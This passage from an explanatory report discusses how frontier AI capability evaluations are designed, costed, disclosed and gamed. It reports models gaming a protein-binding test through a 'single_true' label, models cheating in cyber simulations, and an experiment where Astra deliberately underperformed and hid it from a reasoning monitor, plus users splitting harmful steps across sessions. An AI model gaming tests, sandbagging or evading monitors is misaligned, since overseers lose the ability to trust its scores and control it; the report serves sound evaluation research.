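In the example, the staged option needs fewer than half as many outcome tests. This saving matters because human trials and expert assessments, unlike automated component tests, do not get cheaper with repetition. The saving would shrink if nearly every new model passed the screen, as already happens with saturated tests.

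The choice of measure also affects who can comply. A large company can pay for laboratory trials and expert teams, while a small developer might be able to afford only automated tests. A cheap alternative is to compare a small model with a stronger one that has already been tested, as Anthropic did with Haiku 5.5. This works only if the stronger model's result is sound and the smaller one has no unusual skill of its own.

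### Disclosing hazards

A realistic cyber test can create the hazard it is meant to measure. OpenAI's tests of Astra produced working attacks on a browser and an operating system that people use. OpenAI reported the flaws to the companies responsible and withheld the products' names because some systems may still be vulnerable. Component tests are not always safer, since Astra also found new flaws during the updated version of ExploitBench.

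In biology, describing a threat in detail is often hazardous in itself. OpenAI tested its safeguards with three detailed scenarios it had developed, each with a different pathogen and actor, and shared them only with trusted outsiders. A staged evaluation needs a detailed pathway for its second test, so more people have to handle hazardous information and the public is less able to check the reasoning behind a decision.

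### Gaming the result

Both kinds of test can give misleading results if a model finds a shortcut. OpenAI retired a test in which models had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target. The models were not supposed to know how many answers were correct, but some unfinished versions of Astra worked out that only one was, because a label included the phrase "single_true". In cybersecurity, AISI found models cheating in simulations as well as in its shorter tests.

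A model could also hide its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. In some of these runs, OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, and an automated monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably. The experiment weakens any decision that relies on a low score, although it does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

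Developers can influence results too. If safeguards are required only after a trial proves uplift, a company has little reason to run a large trial, because a small one will probably find nothing significant. Relying on component scores instead gives the company a reason to set high thresholds or drop inconvenient tests. OpenAI chose its own thresholds for Astra and is considering retiring two of the three High-level biology tests that the model passed. Saturation is a legitimate reason to retire a test, but an outside body could make that decision without the same conflict of interest. It could also decide in advance how large a trial must be before a negative result counts.

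### Choosing the safeguards

Component results usually help a developer choose safeguards more than outcome results do. OpenAI thinks a novice would need repeated, specific advice on laboratory problems, so it worries less about one harmful answer getting past a filter than about persistent attempts to get help. It therefore combines refusals with filters and account bans, which interrupt such attempts. If a trial showed only that more novices had succeeded, a developer would not know which kind of help had made the difference.

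Safeguards that check each request separately can miss harmful combinations. OpenAI notes that a user can spread permitted steps across several sessions, accounts or products and assemble them into an attack, so it assesses cyber risk across whole operations and campaigns. Developers can use end-to-end simulations to identify which combinations a monitor should detect, even if they have already decided to add safeguards based on component scores.
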